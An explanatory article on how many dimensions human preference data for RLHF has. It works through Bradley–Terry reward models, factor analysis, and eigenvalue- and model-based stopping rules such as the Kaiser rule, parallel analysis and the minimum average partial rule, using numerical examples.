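# How many dimensions human feedback has, and how to decide

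## What is being counted when someone counts the dimensions of human feedback?

In AI training, human feedback means people's recorded judgments of a system's output. Developers of language models collect it because there is no formula a computer could use to check many of the qualities they want in an answer, such as clarity or tact. They show people two answers to the same request, ask which is better, and train the model to give more answers like the ones people picked. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

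Some researchers who study human feedback report that preferences are low-dimensional, meaning that a few underlying qualities account for nearly everything people choose. Others report many separate directions. Each report depends on a table of numbers, a way of breaking that table into parts, and a stopping rule, which is a procedure for deciding how many parts to keep. Psychologists have worked on the same problem for decades because they want to know how many abilities or traits lie behind the answers to a test. *How Many Factors to Retain in Exploratory Factor Analysis* (2025), a review of their methods, still calls choosing the number "a decisive, yet very difficult decision".

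### From choices to a single score

Annotators, who may be people or models standing in for them, can supply two kinds of record. A rating scores a single answer, say from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, while a preference compares answers. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, reports that developers commonly train on comparisons and keep ratings as extra information. Annotators may compare answers on a scale with as many as eight steps, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but developers usually keep only which answer won. Ratings can also be turned into preferences, which then contain no information that the ratings lacked. The UltraFeedback team, for example, paired the highest-rated answer to each request in its dataset with a randomly chosen lower-rated one.

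No developer can ask a person about every answer a system produces during training, so the developer trains a reward model: a model that learns from preference data to score answers. The standard version rests on the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of the course that goes with the textbook, derives as follows. Give each answer a positive strength $p$, and let the chance that answer $i$ beats answer $j$ be its share of the two strengths, $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Now write each strength as $p = e^{r}$, so that $r$ can be any number, positive or negative. Put these into the share, divide top and bottom by $e^{r_i}$, and the chance becomes what mathematicians call the logistic function of the difference between the two numbers:

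$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}.$$

The number $r$ is the reward. Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time, an answer that leads by one point wins 73 percent of the time, and one that leads by two points wins 88 percent of the time. Adding ten points to every answer's reward doesn't change these percentages, because the formula uses only differences. To compute $r$ from text, developers usually start with a language model, which turns a request and an answer into a long list of numbers (its internal representation). They then add a final step that multiplies each number by a weight and sums the results. Training adjusts the model and these weights until the winners in the preference data score higher than the losers.

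A reward model gives each answer one number, which places all answers on a single line. In this sense, it assumes one dimension. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the assumptions behind it: preferences are transitive (if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C), a single scalar determines them, only the difference in reward matters, and it doesn't matter which annotator judged.

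A single reward requires more than transitive preferences. Under Bradley–Terry, the log odds of each comparison equal the difference in reward, so they must sum to zero around any loop of answers, such as from X to Y to Z and back to X. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, proves that a single reward can reproduce the choice probabilities exactly if and only if this holds for every loop. In one of Xing's examples, converted to percentages, X beats Y 60 percent of the time, Y beats Z 88 percent of the time, and X beats Z 60 percent of the time. The majorities consistently rank X first and Z last. But under Bradley–Terry, the first two percentages imply that X beats Z about 92 percent of the time. No single reward fits all three comparisons, and when the three pairs are equally common, the fitted reward puts Y above X. Xing attributes the mismatch to annotators noticing some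 differences more easily than others. A near-even vote can mean that two answers are equally good, or that the difference between them is hard to see.

Xing tested how badly real feedback breaks the rule, using votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two language models. After filtering, there were 15,001 decisive votes on 74 pairs of models. The part of the log odds that runs in loops made up 4.2 percent of the total, where sampling noise alone would give about 2.5 percent ($p = 0.008$). So the violation looks real, but it is tiny. Using the best single score loses 0.0034 bits per comparison, when a two-way vote can carry at most one bit. This supports the single score only in part, because the test scored whole models. The votes pool many requests and many voters, and pooling can itself create loops or, presumably, remove them.

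A model doesn't have to place answers on a line. In *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) give each answer a vector with an even number of coordinates. In the smallest case, answer $i$ has two coordinates, $(a_i, b_i)$, and the log odds that it beats answer $j$ are $a_i b_j - b_i a_j$. If every $b$ is the same constant, this is the Bradley–Terry model. If both coordinates vary, three answers spaced evenly around a circle can each beat the next, as in rock-paper-scissors. On preferences constructed to be cyclic, their model predicted almost perfectly, while the Bradley–Terry model did no better than guessing.

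A single score can fit human feedback perfectly even when people care about many things, because a weighted sum of twenty qualities is still one number. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and the annotator's own psychology among the things that a reward model combines. Finding out how many qualities went into the score requires other methods.

### Eigenvalues, components and factors

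Suppose annotators rate a large set of answers on correctness and on completeness, and the two ratings correlate at $r$ (the usual letter for a correlation; the reward is a different quantity). Put both ratings on the same scale, with variance one. Their correlation matrix is

$$R=\begin{pmatrix}1 & r\\ r & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying this matrix by the direction $(1,1)$ gives $(1+r,\,1+r)$, which is the same direction stretched by $1+r$. Multiplying it by $(1,-1)$ stretches that direction by $1-r$. These two factors are the eigenvalues, and each equals the variance of the data along its direction. The direction $(1,1)$ is overall goodness, high on both ratings or low on both. The direction $(1,-1)$ is how much more correct an answer is than complete. The eigenvalues add up to 2 because each rating has a variance of 1. With $r=0$ both are 1, so the two directions carry equal variance.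 With $r=0.6$ they are 1.6 and 0.4, so overall goodness carries 80 percent of the variance. With $r=1$ they are 2 and 0, so the second direction carries none. Most real cases lie in between, where somebody has to decide whether the direction with the smaller eigenvalue is worth keeping.

A principal component is a weighted sum of the observed variables that captures as much of the remaining variance as possible. Applying the two directions above to the ratings gives the principal components. Together they account for all the variance in the data, including variance specific to one rating, such as that caused by an annotator's slip or an oddly worded question.

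Factor analysis starts from a different idea: that the ratings correlate because something unobserved influences both. The unobserved something is a factor, and the strength with which a rating depends on it is a loading. In the notation of Preacher, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Choosing the Optimal Number of Factors in Exploratory Factor Analysis*, the ratings $x$ of one answer are

$$x = \Lambda\xi + \delta,$$

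where $\xi$ holds the answer's scores on $m$ factors, $\Lambda$ is the table of loadings, and $\delta$ holds what is unique to each rating. The model takes the unique parts to be uncorrelated with the factors and with one another. The cross terms therefore drop out when one works out the correlations, leaving

$$R = \Lambda\Phi\Lambda' + \Psi.$$

Here $\Phi$ contains the correlations among the factors, the prime means that rows and columns change places, and $\Psi$ has the unique variances on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. Those zeros are the whole point. Every correlation between two different ratings has to come from the factors, and the number of dimensions is the smallest $m$ that manages it. (Many tables of loadings fit equally well for a given $m$, and analysts pick one that they can interpret. That affects what they call the factors, and leaves the number alone.)

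In the two-rating case, one factor is enough to explain the correlation, but capturing all of the variance takes two principal components. A single factor with a loading of $\sqrt{0.6}\approx 0.77$ on each rating reproduces the correlation of 0.6 exactly and leaves each rating a unique variance of 0.4. (Two ratings are too few to determine the loadings, so equal ones are assumed for convenience.) The first principal component captures 80 percent of the variance but implies a correlation of 0.8, which adding the second component lowers to 0.6.

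On real data, the number of dimensions can depend on whether one counts components or factors. In *What can the Real World do for simulation studies*, Bollmann, Heene and colleagues (2015) applied two versions of one stopping rule, one for components and one for factors. The rule kept five components or six factors on thirty personality scores from 11,724 people, and two components or four factors on nine intelligence subtests.

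### Three tables from the same feedback

Counting dimensions requires a table of data, and human feedback can be arranged into at least three. The first has a row for each answer and a column for each rated quality. Its dimensions are the ways in which answers differ in quality, to the extent that the ratings capture them. The second has a row for each pair of answers and a column for each coordinate of a model's internal representation, and each entry is the winning answer's coordinate minus the losing answer's. Its dimensions are directions in that representation. The third has a row for each person and a column for each comparison, and its dimensions are the ways in which people disagree. Researchers call the number of dimensions in any of these tables "the dimensionality of preferences".

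An invented dataset shows how little the three are related. Four answers to one question have the following properties, with +1 for yes and −1 for no.

| Answer | Correct | Sourced | Short | Plain | Bulleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| B | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| C | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| D | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Annotators rate the first four properties but not bullet points. When they compare answers, every annotator weighs correctness twice as heavily as shortness and ignores the rest. A therefore gets 3 points, B gets 1, C gets −1 and D gets −3, and everyone picks the answer with more points. A small language model represents each answer by three coordinates for whether it is correct, short and bulleted.

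In the table of ratings, "correct" and "sourced" always agree, "short" and "plain" always agree, and the two pairs are unrelated. The eigenvalues are 2, 2, 0 and 0, so there are two dimensions. Because the ratings contain no noise, the number of components equals the number of factors.

The table of pairs has six rows. A beats B with a difference of (0, 2, 2) in the three coordinates, A beats C with (2, 0, 2), A beats D with (2, 2, 0), and so on. These differences spread equally over three directions, so the count is three. Bulleting is as large a direction as correctness, even though no annotator cares about it. But a reward model needs only one direction to get every choice right, the one that adds two parts correctness to one part shortness.

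In the table of people every row is identical. People differ on zero dimensions. (An analyst who forgot to subtract the average row would count one, the pattern that everybody shares.)

Small changes to the example can change one count without changing another. If half the annotators weigh shortness twice as heavily as correctness, they prefer C to B but agree with the others on the remaining five pairs. The table of people then gains a dimension, while the ratings stay the same. A single reward can only record B and C as tied, which describes neither group. If the annotators' values instead stay as they were, but we collect only answers that are correct and short, like A, or wrong and long, like D, all four ratings rise and fall together, so the ratings have one dimension.

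### Is there a true number?

The invented dataset has true counts because its inventor chose them. In simulation studies, researchers likewise choose a number of factors, generate artificial data from them, and check whether a stopping rule recovers that number. Real feedback has no known true count, and many specialists doubt that one could exist.

Their argument is about minor factors, which are real but weak sources of shared variance. Two ratings may correlate slightly because they sat next to each other on the screen, or because both questions used the word "clear". *Sample Size in Factor Analysis* (MacCallum, Widaman and colleagues, 2001), which builds on a framework MacCallum and Tucker published in 1991, adds that the factor model also never holds exactly because factors may influence the variables in nonlinear ways and loadings may differ from person to person. It represents what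 the model misses as an extra term in the equation for $R$. With that term, even the loadings have no single true value, since different fitting methods divide the misfit differently. Preacher and colleagues go further and consider "correct" an unfortunate word for any number of factors. They cite one view that the true number is probably infinite and another that it is finite but impossible to find. They would rather ask which number is best for a stated purpose.

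Some evidence suggests that weak factors don't interfere with counting the strong ones. MacCallum and colleagues simulated tests with 20 variables, either three or seven major factors, and 180 minor ones, and drew 7,200 samples. The lack of fit caused by the minor factors explained less than 1 percent of the variation in how well the samples recovered the major factors, while the share of the variables' variance due to common factors explained 42 percent.

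But in that study the researchers always gave the analysis the right number of major factors. Small disturbances can cause errors when the analysis has to find that number. Bollmann and colleagues simulated data with five factors, and one common stopping rule gave the correct number in 99 percent of samples. When they added the small leftover correlations, between −0.10 and 0.15, that they had measured in real personality data, the same rule was correct in only 14 percent of samples, while another fell from 96 to 93 percent. On the real data, five rules gave 5, 5, 6, 22 and 29 factors, and 29 was the most the analysis allowed.

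Even in a simulation, the true number of factors depends on a decision. A simulated test with three major factors and 180 minor ones contains 183 factors, and the researchers have decided to count only three. That seems reasonable, but it means "three" is an approximation that somebody chose. The same is true of any small number that anyone reports for human feedback.

### What the count is for

Preacher and colleagues distinguish between describing the structure behind the data as faithfully as a simple model can and predicting new data from the same source. These two purposes can call for different numbers of factors because prediction error has two parts. The error from using too simple a model shrinks as factors are added, while the error from estimating too many quantities from too few cases grows.

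They tried both on a questionnaire in which high school students had rated 30 statements about their values. Using half of the 425 complete responses, they judged that three factors came closest to the underlying structure, though four were defensible. When they tested the fitted models on the other half, the model with seven factors predicted best. The gap tends to widen with more data, because weak factors can also be estimated from a large sample. In extremely large samples, a model with no simplification at all predicts best. Preference datasets can be very large, so a count chosen by held-out accuracy (the share of unseen preferences that a model gets right) may depend as much on the size of the dataset as on the people in it.

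In RLHF, developers may also count dimensions to build a training target, a purpose psychologists seldom have to consider. The count is then the number of qualities the reward should respond to. The share of variance a quality explains is a poor guide to whether it should be included. If one answer in a thousand contains dangerous advice, danger accounts for almost none of the variance in the ratings and almost none of the preferences, but developers still want the reward to fall when it appears. How much a quality helps predict preferences is a poor guide too. Lambert points out that developers train a reward model to classify preferences correctly, but they care about how good the system becomes after training on its scores.

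The four invented answers show the difference. Suppose the preference data contain only A, B and C. A reward equal to correctness plus bulleting predicts all three choices, since A is the only bulleted answer and also the best. But it gives D, which is wrong, long and bulleted, the same score as B and a higher score than C, although every annotator would rank D last. The annotators actually use correctness and shortness. Both rewards draw on two qualities, so counting dimensions would not tell them apart.

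## How do rules based on eigenvalues work?

The most popular stopping rules use only the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix, sorted from largest to smallest. Each rule sets one cutoff for all the eigenvalues or a separate cutoff for each position in the list, and the analyst keeps the components or factors whose eigenvalues are above it. Since an eigenvalue is an amount of variance, the rules differ in how much variance a dimension must account for to be kept.

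### Twelve rated qualities

Suppose annotators rate a large set of answers on twelve qualities, four each on substance, style and tone. Each group of four reflects one factor. Every rating has a loading of 0.7 on its own group's factor and 0 on the other two, and each pair of factors correlates at φ. Two ratings from the same group then correlate at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and two from different groups at 0.49φ.

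To find the eigenvalues, multiply the correlation matrix by a direction and see how far it stretches, as with the two ratings earlier. The direction that weights all twelve ratings equally stretches by 1 + 3(0.49) + 8(0.49φ), because each rating correlates with itself, three others in its group and eight outside it. A direction that sets one group against another stretches by 1 + 3(0.49) − 4(0.49φ), and there are two independent directions like this. Setting ratings within one group against each other gives 1 − 0.49, and there are nine independent ways to do that. So

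$$\lambda_1 = 2.47+3.92\varphi,\qquad \lambda_2=\lambda_3=2.47-1.96\varphi,\qquad \lambda_4=\dots=\lambda_{12}=0.51.$$

*An Empirical Kaiser Criterion* (Braeken and van Assen, 2017) gives the general formula for any number of groups. The correct number of dimensions is three whether φ is 0.5 or 0.8, but the first three eigenvalues change from 4.43, 1.49 and 1.49 to 5.61, 0.90 and 0.90. A φ of 0.8 could occur if an annotator's overall impression of an answer affects every rating.

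### The Kaiser rule

In 1960 Henry Kaiser proposed keeping every component whose eigenvalue is above 1. SPSS and SAS, two widely used statistics programs, still apply this rule by default. *A Comparison of Methods for Determining the Number of Factors to Retain* (2025) gives the usual reason, which is that a standardized rating has a variance of 1, so a component with an eigenvalue below 1 carries less variance than a single rating. Braeken and van Assen give two more reasons. If the ratings were all unrelated, every eigenvalue in the population would be exactly 1, so a higher population eigenvalue means that some ratings are related. Kaiser also argued that a factor's scores have positive reliability only if its eigenvalue exceeds 1.

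In the example, the rule finds three factors at φ = 0.5 and one at φ = 0.8. The count changes at φ = 0.75, where 2.47 − 1.96φ = 1. This threshold doesn't depend on the loading. With $J$ ratings per group and any loading $a$, the second eigenvalue is $1+(J-1)a^2-J\varphi a^2$, which equals 1 when φ = (J − 1)/J. Adding ratings to each group therefore helps the rule find all three factors, while using ratings with higher loadings doesn't. With six ratings per group instead of four, the second and third eigenvalues at φ = 0.8 rise to 1.10 and the rule finds all three. So the count depends partly on how many questions someone happened to write about each quality.

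Louis Guttman proved in 1954 that the number of population eigenvalues above 1 can't exceed the number of factors. This count is therefore a lower bound, but the Kaiser rule treats it as an estimate. *Estimating Number of Factors by Adjusted Eigenvalues Thresholding* (Fan, Guo and Zheng, 2019) gives conditions under which the bound is exact. Among other things, there must be enough variables, and the factors can't differ too much in strength. Twelve ratings are too few when φ = 0.8.

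### Elbows and percentages

In Raymond Cattell's scree test, from 1966, the analyst plots the eigenvalues from largest to smallest, looks for the "elbow" where a steep fall turns into a gentle slope, and keeps the components to its left. At φ = 0.5 the plot drops from 4.43 to 1.49, levels off, then drops again to 0.51. This makes two elbows, so an analyst could reasonably keep either one component or three.

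Later authors replaced visual judgment with formulas. One formula, described by Fan and colleagues, chooses the number of factors at which the ratio of an eigenvalue to the next one is largest. The first ratio is 4.43/1.49 = 2.97 and the third is 1.49/0.51 = 2.92, so this formula gives one factor. If φ were 0.49, it would give three. At φ = 0.8 the first ratio is easily the largest, but the eigenvalues still drop from 0.90 to 0.51, and with enough data a careful person would see that drop on the plot. The scree test can use this information, which the Kaiser rule discards.

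Other analysts set a cut-off for the share of variance explained. Component $k$ accounts for a share $\lambda_k/p$ of the total variance of $p$ standardized variables. *Assessing the Structure of the Ways of Coping Questionnaire in Fibromyalgia Patients* lists the cut-offs in use: 5 or 10 percent for each factor, or 70 or 80 percent for all retained factors together. With twelve ratings, 5 percent corresponds to an eigenvalue of 0.6 and 10 percent to 1.2. The 5 percent rule therefore finds three factors even at φ = 0.8, but this is luck, because the eigenvalue required rises with the number of ratings. With forty ratings, it would be 2.

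A cut-off on the cumulative percentage of variance does worse. The first three eigenvalues add up to 7.41, or 62 percent of the total variance, whatever φ is, so reaching 70 percent takes five components and reaching 80 percent takes eight. The components after the third contain only variance unique to single ratings. If the analyst instead uses percentages of the variance that ratings share, the first two factors at φ = 0.5 make up 83 percent, and both cut-offs stop at two. A claim that a few dimensions "explain 80 percent of the variance" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies total or shared variance.

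### How large eigenvalues get by chance

None of these rules allows for chance. In a table of $n$ answers, two unrelated ratings usually correlate slightly, by about $1/\sqrt n$ in either direction, or 0.07 for 200 answers. Principal components analysis picks the directions with the most variance, so the first eigenvalues include some of this error (Caron, 2019).

Vladimir Marchenko and Leonid Pastur worked out in 1967 how far the eigenvalues spread. For a large table of unrelated, standardized variables, nearly all of them lie between $(1-\sqrt{p/n})^2$ and

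$$\left(1+\sqrt{p/n}\right)^2.$$

This upper edge depends only on the ratio of variables to rows. With twelve ratings, it is 1.55 at 200 rows, 1.16 at 2,000 and 1.007 at a million. At 200 rows, the eigenvalues of pure noise run from about 0.57 to 1.55. Roughly half are above 1, so the Kaiser rule would keep around six factors even though the data contain none.

The formula describes the limit as tables grow large, but it also works well on small ones. *Re-evaluation of the psychometric properties of ATE following changes in euthanasia regulations* analysed 778 people's answers to ten questions. The formula gives an edge of 1.24 for a table of that size, and in 1,000 simulated random datasets the 95th percentile of the largest eigenvalue was 1.229.

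Fan and colleagues used this theory to fix the Kaiser rule. They first correct each sample eigenvalue for its upward bias, then compare the corrected value with a threshold of $1+\sqrt{p/(n-1)}$, which is 1.25 for twelve ratings and 200 rows. They prove that this threshold is the best possible in large tables, because below it there are populations in which no method based on sample eigenvalues can reliably recover the number of factors. They also recommend correlations over covariances, because a single unusually noisy variable can be counted as an extra factor when variables keep their original scales. But their threshold never falls below 1, so at φ = 0.8 their method also misses two of the three factors in the twelve ratings.

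### Parallel analysis

*A rationale and test for the number of factors in factor analysis* (Horn, 1965) proposed parallel analysis, a method that simulates the effects of chance directly.

1. Compute the eigenvalues of the real correlation matrix.
2. Generate many tables of unrelated random numbers with the same numbers of rows and columns, and compute the eigenvalues of each.
3. For each place in the list, take the average of the random eigenvalues. This gives one threshold for the largest eigenvalue, a lower one for the second, and so on.
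4. Compare the real eigenvalues with these thresholds in order, and stop at the first one that falls short.

Notes from the journal Psychometrika explain that "parallel" refers to these random tables.

Many analysts now use a version that Andreas Buja and Nermin Eyuboglu proposed in 1992, which shuffles each column of the real table separately. Each quality keeps its own distribution of scores, even if most are fours and fives, but the scores in a row no longer belong to the same answer. *Deterministic parallel analysis* (Dobriban and Owen, 2019) describes a common set-up with nineteen shuffles, which keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue is larger than the matching eigenvalue from every shuffle. If the real table contains no factors, its largest eigenvalue is equally likely to have any rank among the twenty, so the rule keeps a false first factor one time in twenty.

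Parallel analysis can differ a lot from the Kaiser rule when the data has few rows, as it does when each row is an AI model. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) applied the shuffling version, with 10,000 shuffles, to models' scores on six benchmarks. The second eigenvalue was 1.49, so the Kaiser rule would have kept a second factor. But the 95th percentile of the second eigenvalues from the shuffled data was 1.92, so parallel analysis kept only one factor.

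At φ = 0.5, our twelve ratings have a second eigenvalue of 1.49. With 200 rows, the second and third eigenvalues of random data average only about 1.3 and 1.2. The population values exceed these, so parallel analysis should usually find three factors, though the third might fall short in a particular sample. At φ = 0.8, the second eigenvalue is 0.90. As the number of rows grows, all the random eigenvalues approach 1, so parallel analysis turns into the Kaiser rule and finds one factor however much data there is.

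Thresholds near 1 also weaken the test, because almost any departure from unrelated data will pass it. *semanticfa* (2026), which describes software for analysing questionnaires from numerical representations of their wording, reports this problem. Its random thresholds fell from 1.23 to 1.14 over the first eight eigenvalues, and the software's documentation recommends comparing several rules.

### Mean or percentile, components or factors

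In 1995 Louis Glorfeld suggested replacing Horn's average with the 95th percentile of the random eigenvalues, so that a factor must clearly exceed chance. *Development of the awareness, skills, knowledge*, about a questionnaire on cultural competence, prints both sets of thresholds for 84 questions and 204 people. The last two columns below give the distance from each real eigenvalue to its threshold, with a minus sign where it falls short:

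| Place | Real eigenvalue | Margin over random average | Margin over 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.91 | 0.627 | 0.556 |
| 5 | 2.22 | 0.011 | −0.054 |
| 6 | 2.15 | 0.003 | −0.057 |
| 7 | 1.88 | −0.199 | −0.258 |

Using the average as the threshold would keep six factors, while using the percentile keeps four. The fifth and sixth exceed the average by only 0.011 and 0.003, which is weak evidence for keeping them. Still, *Risky Business*, a review of the risks of factor-analysing survey data, cites a comparison by Cho, Li and Bandalos that found no unequivocal support for the percentile, the stricter threshold. The choice matters less in big tables because the largest random eigenvalue barely varies between simulations.

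A bigger choice is what to put on the diagonal of the correlation matrix. Horn kept the 1s, so his version counts components, whose variance includes what is unique to each rating. In both the real and the random data, the common-factor version replaces each 1 with an estimate of the variance that the rating shares with the others, usually the proportion predictable from them.

At φ = 0.8, the other eleven ratings predict 40 percent of each rating's variance. Putting 0.40 on the diagonal lowers every eigenvalue by 0.60, to 5.01, 0.30, 0.30 and nine slightly negative values. In random data, the ratings predict almost nothing about each other, so the diagonal entries are close to zero and the thresholds shrink towards 0 instead of 1. With 2,000 rows, even the highest threshold is below 0.2, so the common-factor version finds all three factors, which the component version can't do.

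That sensitivity can lead the common-factor version to count minor factors. *Development and preliminary psychometric evaluation of a modified Chinese instrument*, about a questionnaire on exercise and diabetes, used this version and found three eigenvalues above their thresholds: 10.783, 0.593 and 0.405. The first is about eighteen times the second. Chance may not explain the two small factors, but each could easily be a minor one, such as one produced by a few questions with similar wording. *Exploratory Graph Analysis for Factor Retention* reports that the component version has often done better in simulations, and *Comparing the Effects of Different Smoothing Algorithms on the Assessment of Dimensionality* cites a study by Timmerman and Lorenzo-Seva with the same result.

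### The wrong comparison for later factors

Parallel analysis compares every eigenvalue with those from data that contain no factors. This makes sense for the first eigenvalue, but once the analyst has accepted a first factor, the second eigenvalue needs to exceed what chance would produce in data with one factor. Richard Harshman and John Reddon raised this objection in 1983, and Braeken and van Assen explain why it matters.

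The eigenvalues of twelve standardized ratings always add up to 12. At φ = 0.8 the first is 5.61, so the other eleven add up to 6.39 and average 0.58. If there were only one factor, with equal loadings and the same first eigenvalue, all eleven would equal that average in the population. The second and third are each 0.90, well above it. Parallel analysis instead compares them with thresholds above 1, which come from data where no large factor accounts for any of the variance.

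So the objection is logically correct. A large first eigenvalue lowers the later ones but not their thresholds, so the analyst tends to miss factors. This error is small if the factors are unrelated and each has many ratings, but severe if they correlate strongly and each has only a few. Several fixes generate comparison data that contain the factors found so far, which requires a new round of simulation at each step.

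### The empirical Kaiser criterion

Braeken and van Assen wanted a correction that needs no simulation. They start from the upper edge for random data and lower it according to how much variance is left. If the observed eigenvalues are $l_1, l_2, \dots$, the threshold for the $j$th is

$$l_j^{\text{ref}}=\max\left[\frac{p-(l_1+\dots+l_{j-1})}{p-j+1}\left(1+\sqrt{p/n}\right)^2,\ 1\right].$$

The fraction is the average variance remaining per eigenvalue, which is the 0.58 from the calculation above. The analyst keeps factors until one fails.

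With φ = 0.5 and 200 rows, the first threshold is 1.55, so the first eigenvalue, 4.43, passes. For the second, the fraction is (12 − 4.43)/11 = 0.69, which lowers the threshold to 1.07, so 1.49 passes. The third threshold would be 0.94, but the formula sets a minimum of 1. The third eigenvalue still passes, and the fourth, 0.51, fails. At φ = 0.8 and 2,000 rows, the minimum changes the result. Without it, the second threshold would be 0.67, and both eigenvalues of 0.90 would pass. With it, they fail, and the criterion finds one factor.

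Braeken and van Assen repeat Kaiser's reliability argument for keeping the floor, but their practical reason is that it excludes minor factors. They constructed a population with four factors, five variables for each, and two pairs of variables that correlated slightly more than the factors implied. The criterion kept fourteen factors in this population without the floor and four with it. In a sample of 200 from it, the criterion with the floor again kept four, while parallel analysis kept one.

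They also tried it on a real questionnaire about guilt and shame, which had four groups of four questions, much like the twelve ratings. In one of the two datasets, the questionnaire's developers had found correlations of 0.67, 0.83 and 0.84 between three pairs of groups. Parallel analysis found two factors in each dataset. The empirical Kaiser criterion found four in one dataset and three in the other, whose fourth eigenvalue was 0.981. These results would look less like a success if the developers' four-factor theory were wrong.

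Anyone who uses the criterion should check how their software computes it. According to *EKC* (2025), the manual page of one package, van Assen reported in June 2025 that several packages had mixed up the observed eigenvalues and the thresholds in the formula. That package has since corrected the error. Another package offers two versions, with instructions to report which one was used.

The table shows the results of applying the rules to the population eigenvalues of the twelve ratings. Rules that use a threshold use the one for 2,000 rows. The correct number of dimensions is three in every case.

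| Rule | φ = 0.5 | φ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Kaiser | 3 | 1 |
| Largest ratio between neighbours | 1 | 1 |
| At least 5 percent of variance each | 3 | 3 |
| At least 10 percent of variance each | 3 | 1 |
| 70 percent of total variance | 5 | 5 |
| 80 percent of total variance | 8 | 8 |
| Parallel analysis, components | 3 | 1 |
| Parallel analysis, common factors | 3 | 3 |
| Empirical Kaiser criterion | 3 | 1 |
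| The same without the floor of 1 | 3 | 3 |

### When a strong factor hides weaker ones

*Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA* (Dobriban, 2017) gave the first rigorous account of why shuffling works. The real table is signal plus noise. Shuffling scatters the signal but leaves the noise statistically unchanged, so the largest eigenvalue of the shuffled table shows how large an eigenvalue noise alone can produce. The proof requires the number of variables to grow at least in proportion to the number of rows, and each factor to affect more than a few variables. It therefore doesn't cover a table with a dozen rated qualities and many thousands of answers. If parallel analysis errs on such a table, Dobriban expects it to find too few factors.

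But the scattered signal becomes extra noise, and a very strong factor can add enough of it to hide a weaker one. Dobriban calls this shadowing. In his simulation, with 500 rows and 300 variables, he held one factor at a strength of 6 (in units that depend on the shape of the table) and increased the other from 6 to 50. Parallel analysis found both until the stronger one reached about 25. Above 35, it consistently found only one.

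A general impression of quality can dominate a table of ratings, so parallel analysis seems likely to miss smaller factors in human feedback. AI benchmark scores provide a hint of this effect. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) ran parallel analysis on language models' scores and found five factors. After an adjustment for the models' size, the first eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34 and a sixth factor appeared. The sixth factor only just passed its threshold, though, and the study kept five.

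Jha (2026), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals*, argues that the newer versions of parallel analysis still perform worse when strong and weak factors are mixed, or when extreme values are common. Jha proposes replacing each score with its rank in its column before shuffling. The theory assumes continuous measurements, but most scores on a five-point rating scale are tied.

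Dobriban and Owen's deterministic parallel analysis replaces the shuffling with a calculation of the upper edge for random data from the column variances. When the columns are standardized, the edge is $(1+\sqrt{p/n})^2$, and every eigenvalue is compared with that same threshold. The method gives the same answer every time, and in their tests it ran ten to fifteen times faster than shuffling. But a strong factor inflates the column variances too, so shadowing remains.

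To keep strong factors from hiding weaker ones, Dobriban and Owen subtract each accepted factor from the table, recalculate the edge from what is left, and test the next factor. In simulations this "deflation" recovered the weaker factors, though the number of factors it kept varied somewhat more. It can also keep accepting factors when it should stop, because every subtraction lowers the edge for the next one. On genetic data from 1,043 people and 9,730 positions in the genome, ordinary parallel analysis kept 212 factors, the deterministic version 122, and the version with deflation 1,042, which is every dimension the table had. A stricter version, which accepts a factor only if the data are good enough to estimate its direction accurately, kept four, although Dobriban and Owen could see clear structure in at least the first eight.

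Deflation keeps too many factors for the twelve ratings in the same way. At φ = 0.8 with 2,000 rows, subtracting the first factor leaves an average variance of 0.53 per rating and lowers the line from 1.16 to about 0.62, so the second factor passes, and then the third. By then the average variance is 0.38 and the line is at 0.44. The nine remaining eigenvalues contain only the unique variance of single ratings, but they are all 0.51, so deflation keeps them too.

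## How do rules that fit and compare models work?

Rules that fit and compare models start with a model with $k$ factors, measure what it fails to explain, and add a factor if too much is left over. Most eigenvalue rules instead use cutoffs that ignore the factors an analyst has already accepted. Model-fitting rules differ in how they measure misfit and how much they allow. Some are designed to find the true number of factors, others the smallest number that approximates the data well, and others the number that best predicts new data.

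These differences are clearest when the three factors behind the twelve rated qualities correlate at φ = 0.8. At that correlation, the Kaiser rule and the component version of parallel analysis find only one factor.

### Minimum average partial

Velicer (1976), in *Determining the Number of Components from the Matrix of Partial Correlations*, suggested removing principal components one at a time and checking how strongly the ratings still correlate. A partial correlation is the correlation between what is left of two ratings after subtracting everything that the removed components predict. If $r^*_{ij}$ is the partial correlation of ratings $i$ and $j$ after removing $m$ components, the average square is

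$$f_m=\frac{1}{p(p-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\left(r^*_{ij}\right)^2.$$

The analyst computes this for every $m$ from 0 to $p-1$ and keeps the number of components with the smallest value. This is the minimum average partial rule, or MAP. For the twelve ratings, the population values are:

| Components removed | φ = 0.5 | φ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.109 | 0.177 |
| 1 | 0.038 | 0.015 |
| 2 | 0.038 | 0.023 |
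| 3 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| 4 | about 0.05 | about 0.05 |

The average doesn't reach zero even at the correct number of components. Removing three components from these ratings amounts to subtracting each group's mean, so the leftovers in each group must add up to zero. This makes them negatively correlated, with a partial correlation of −1/3 for every pair within a group. At φ = 0.5 MAP still finds three factors. At φ = 0.8 these negative correlations outweigh what the second and third components explain, so MAP finds one factor however much data there is. With eight ratings per group, the correlations would shrink to −1/7.

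*Testing the number of required dimensions in exploratory factor analysis* (Achim, 2017) used a later version of MAP that averages fourth powers instead of squares. Fourth powers give the −1/3s more weight, so this version finds only one factor even at φ = 0.5.

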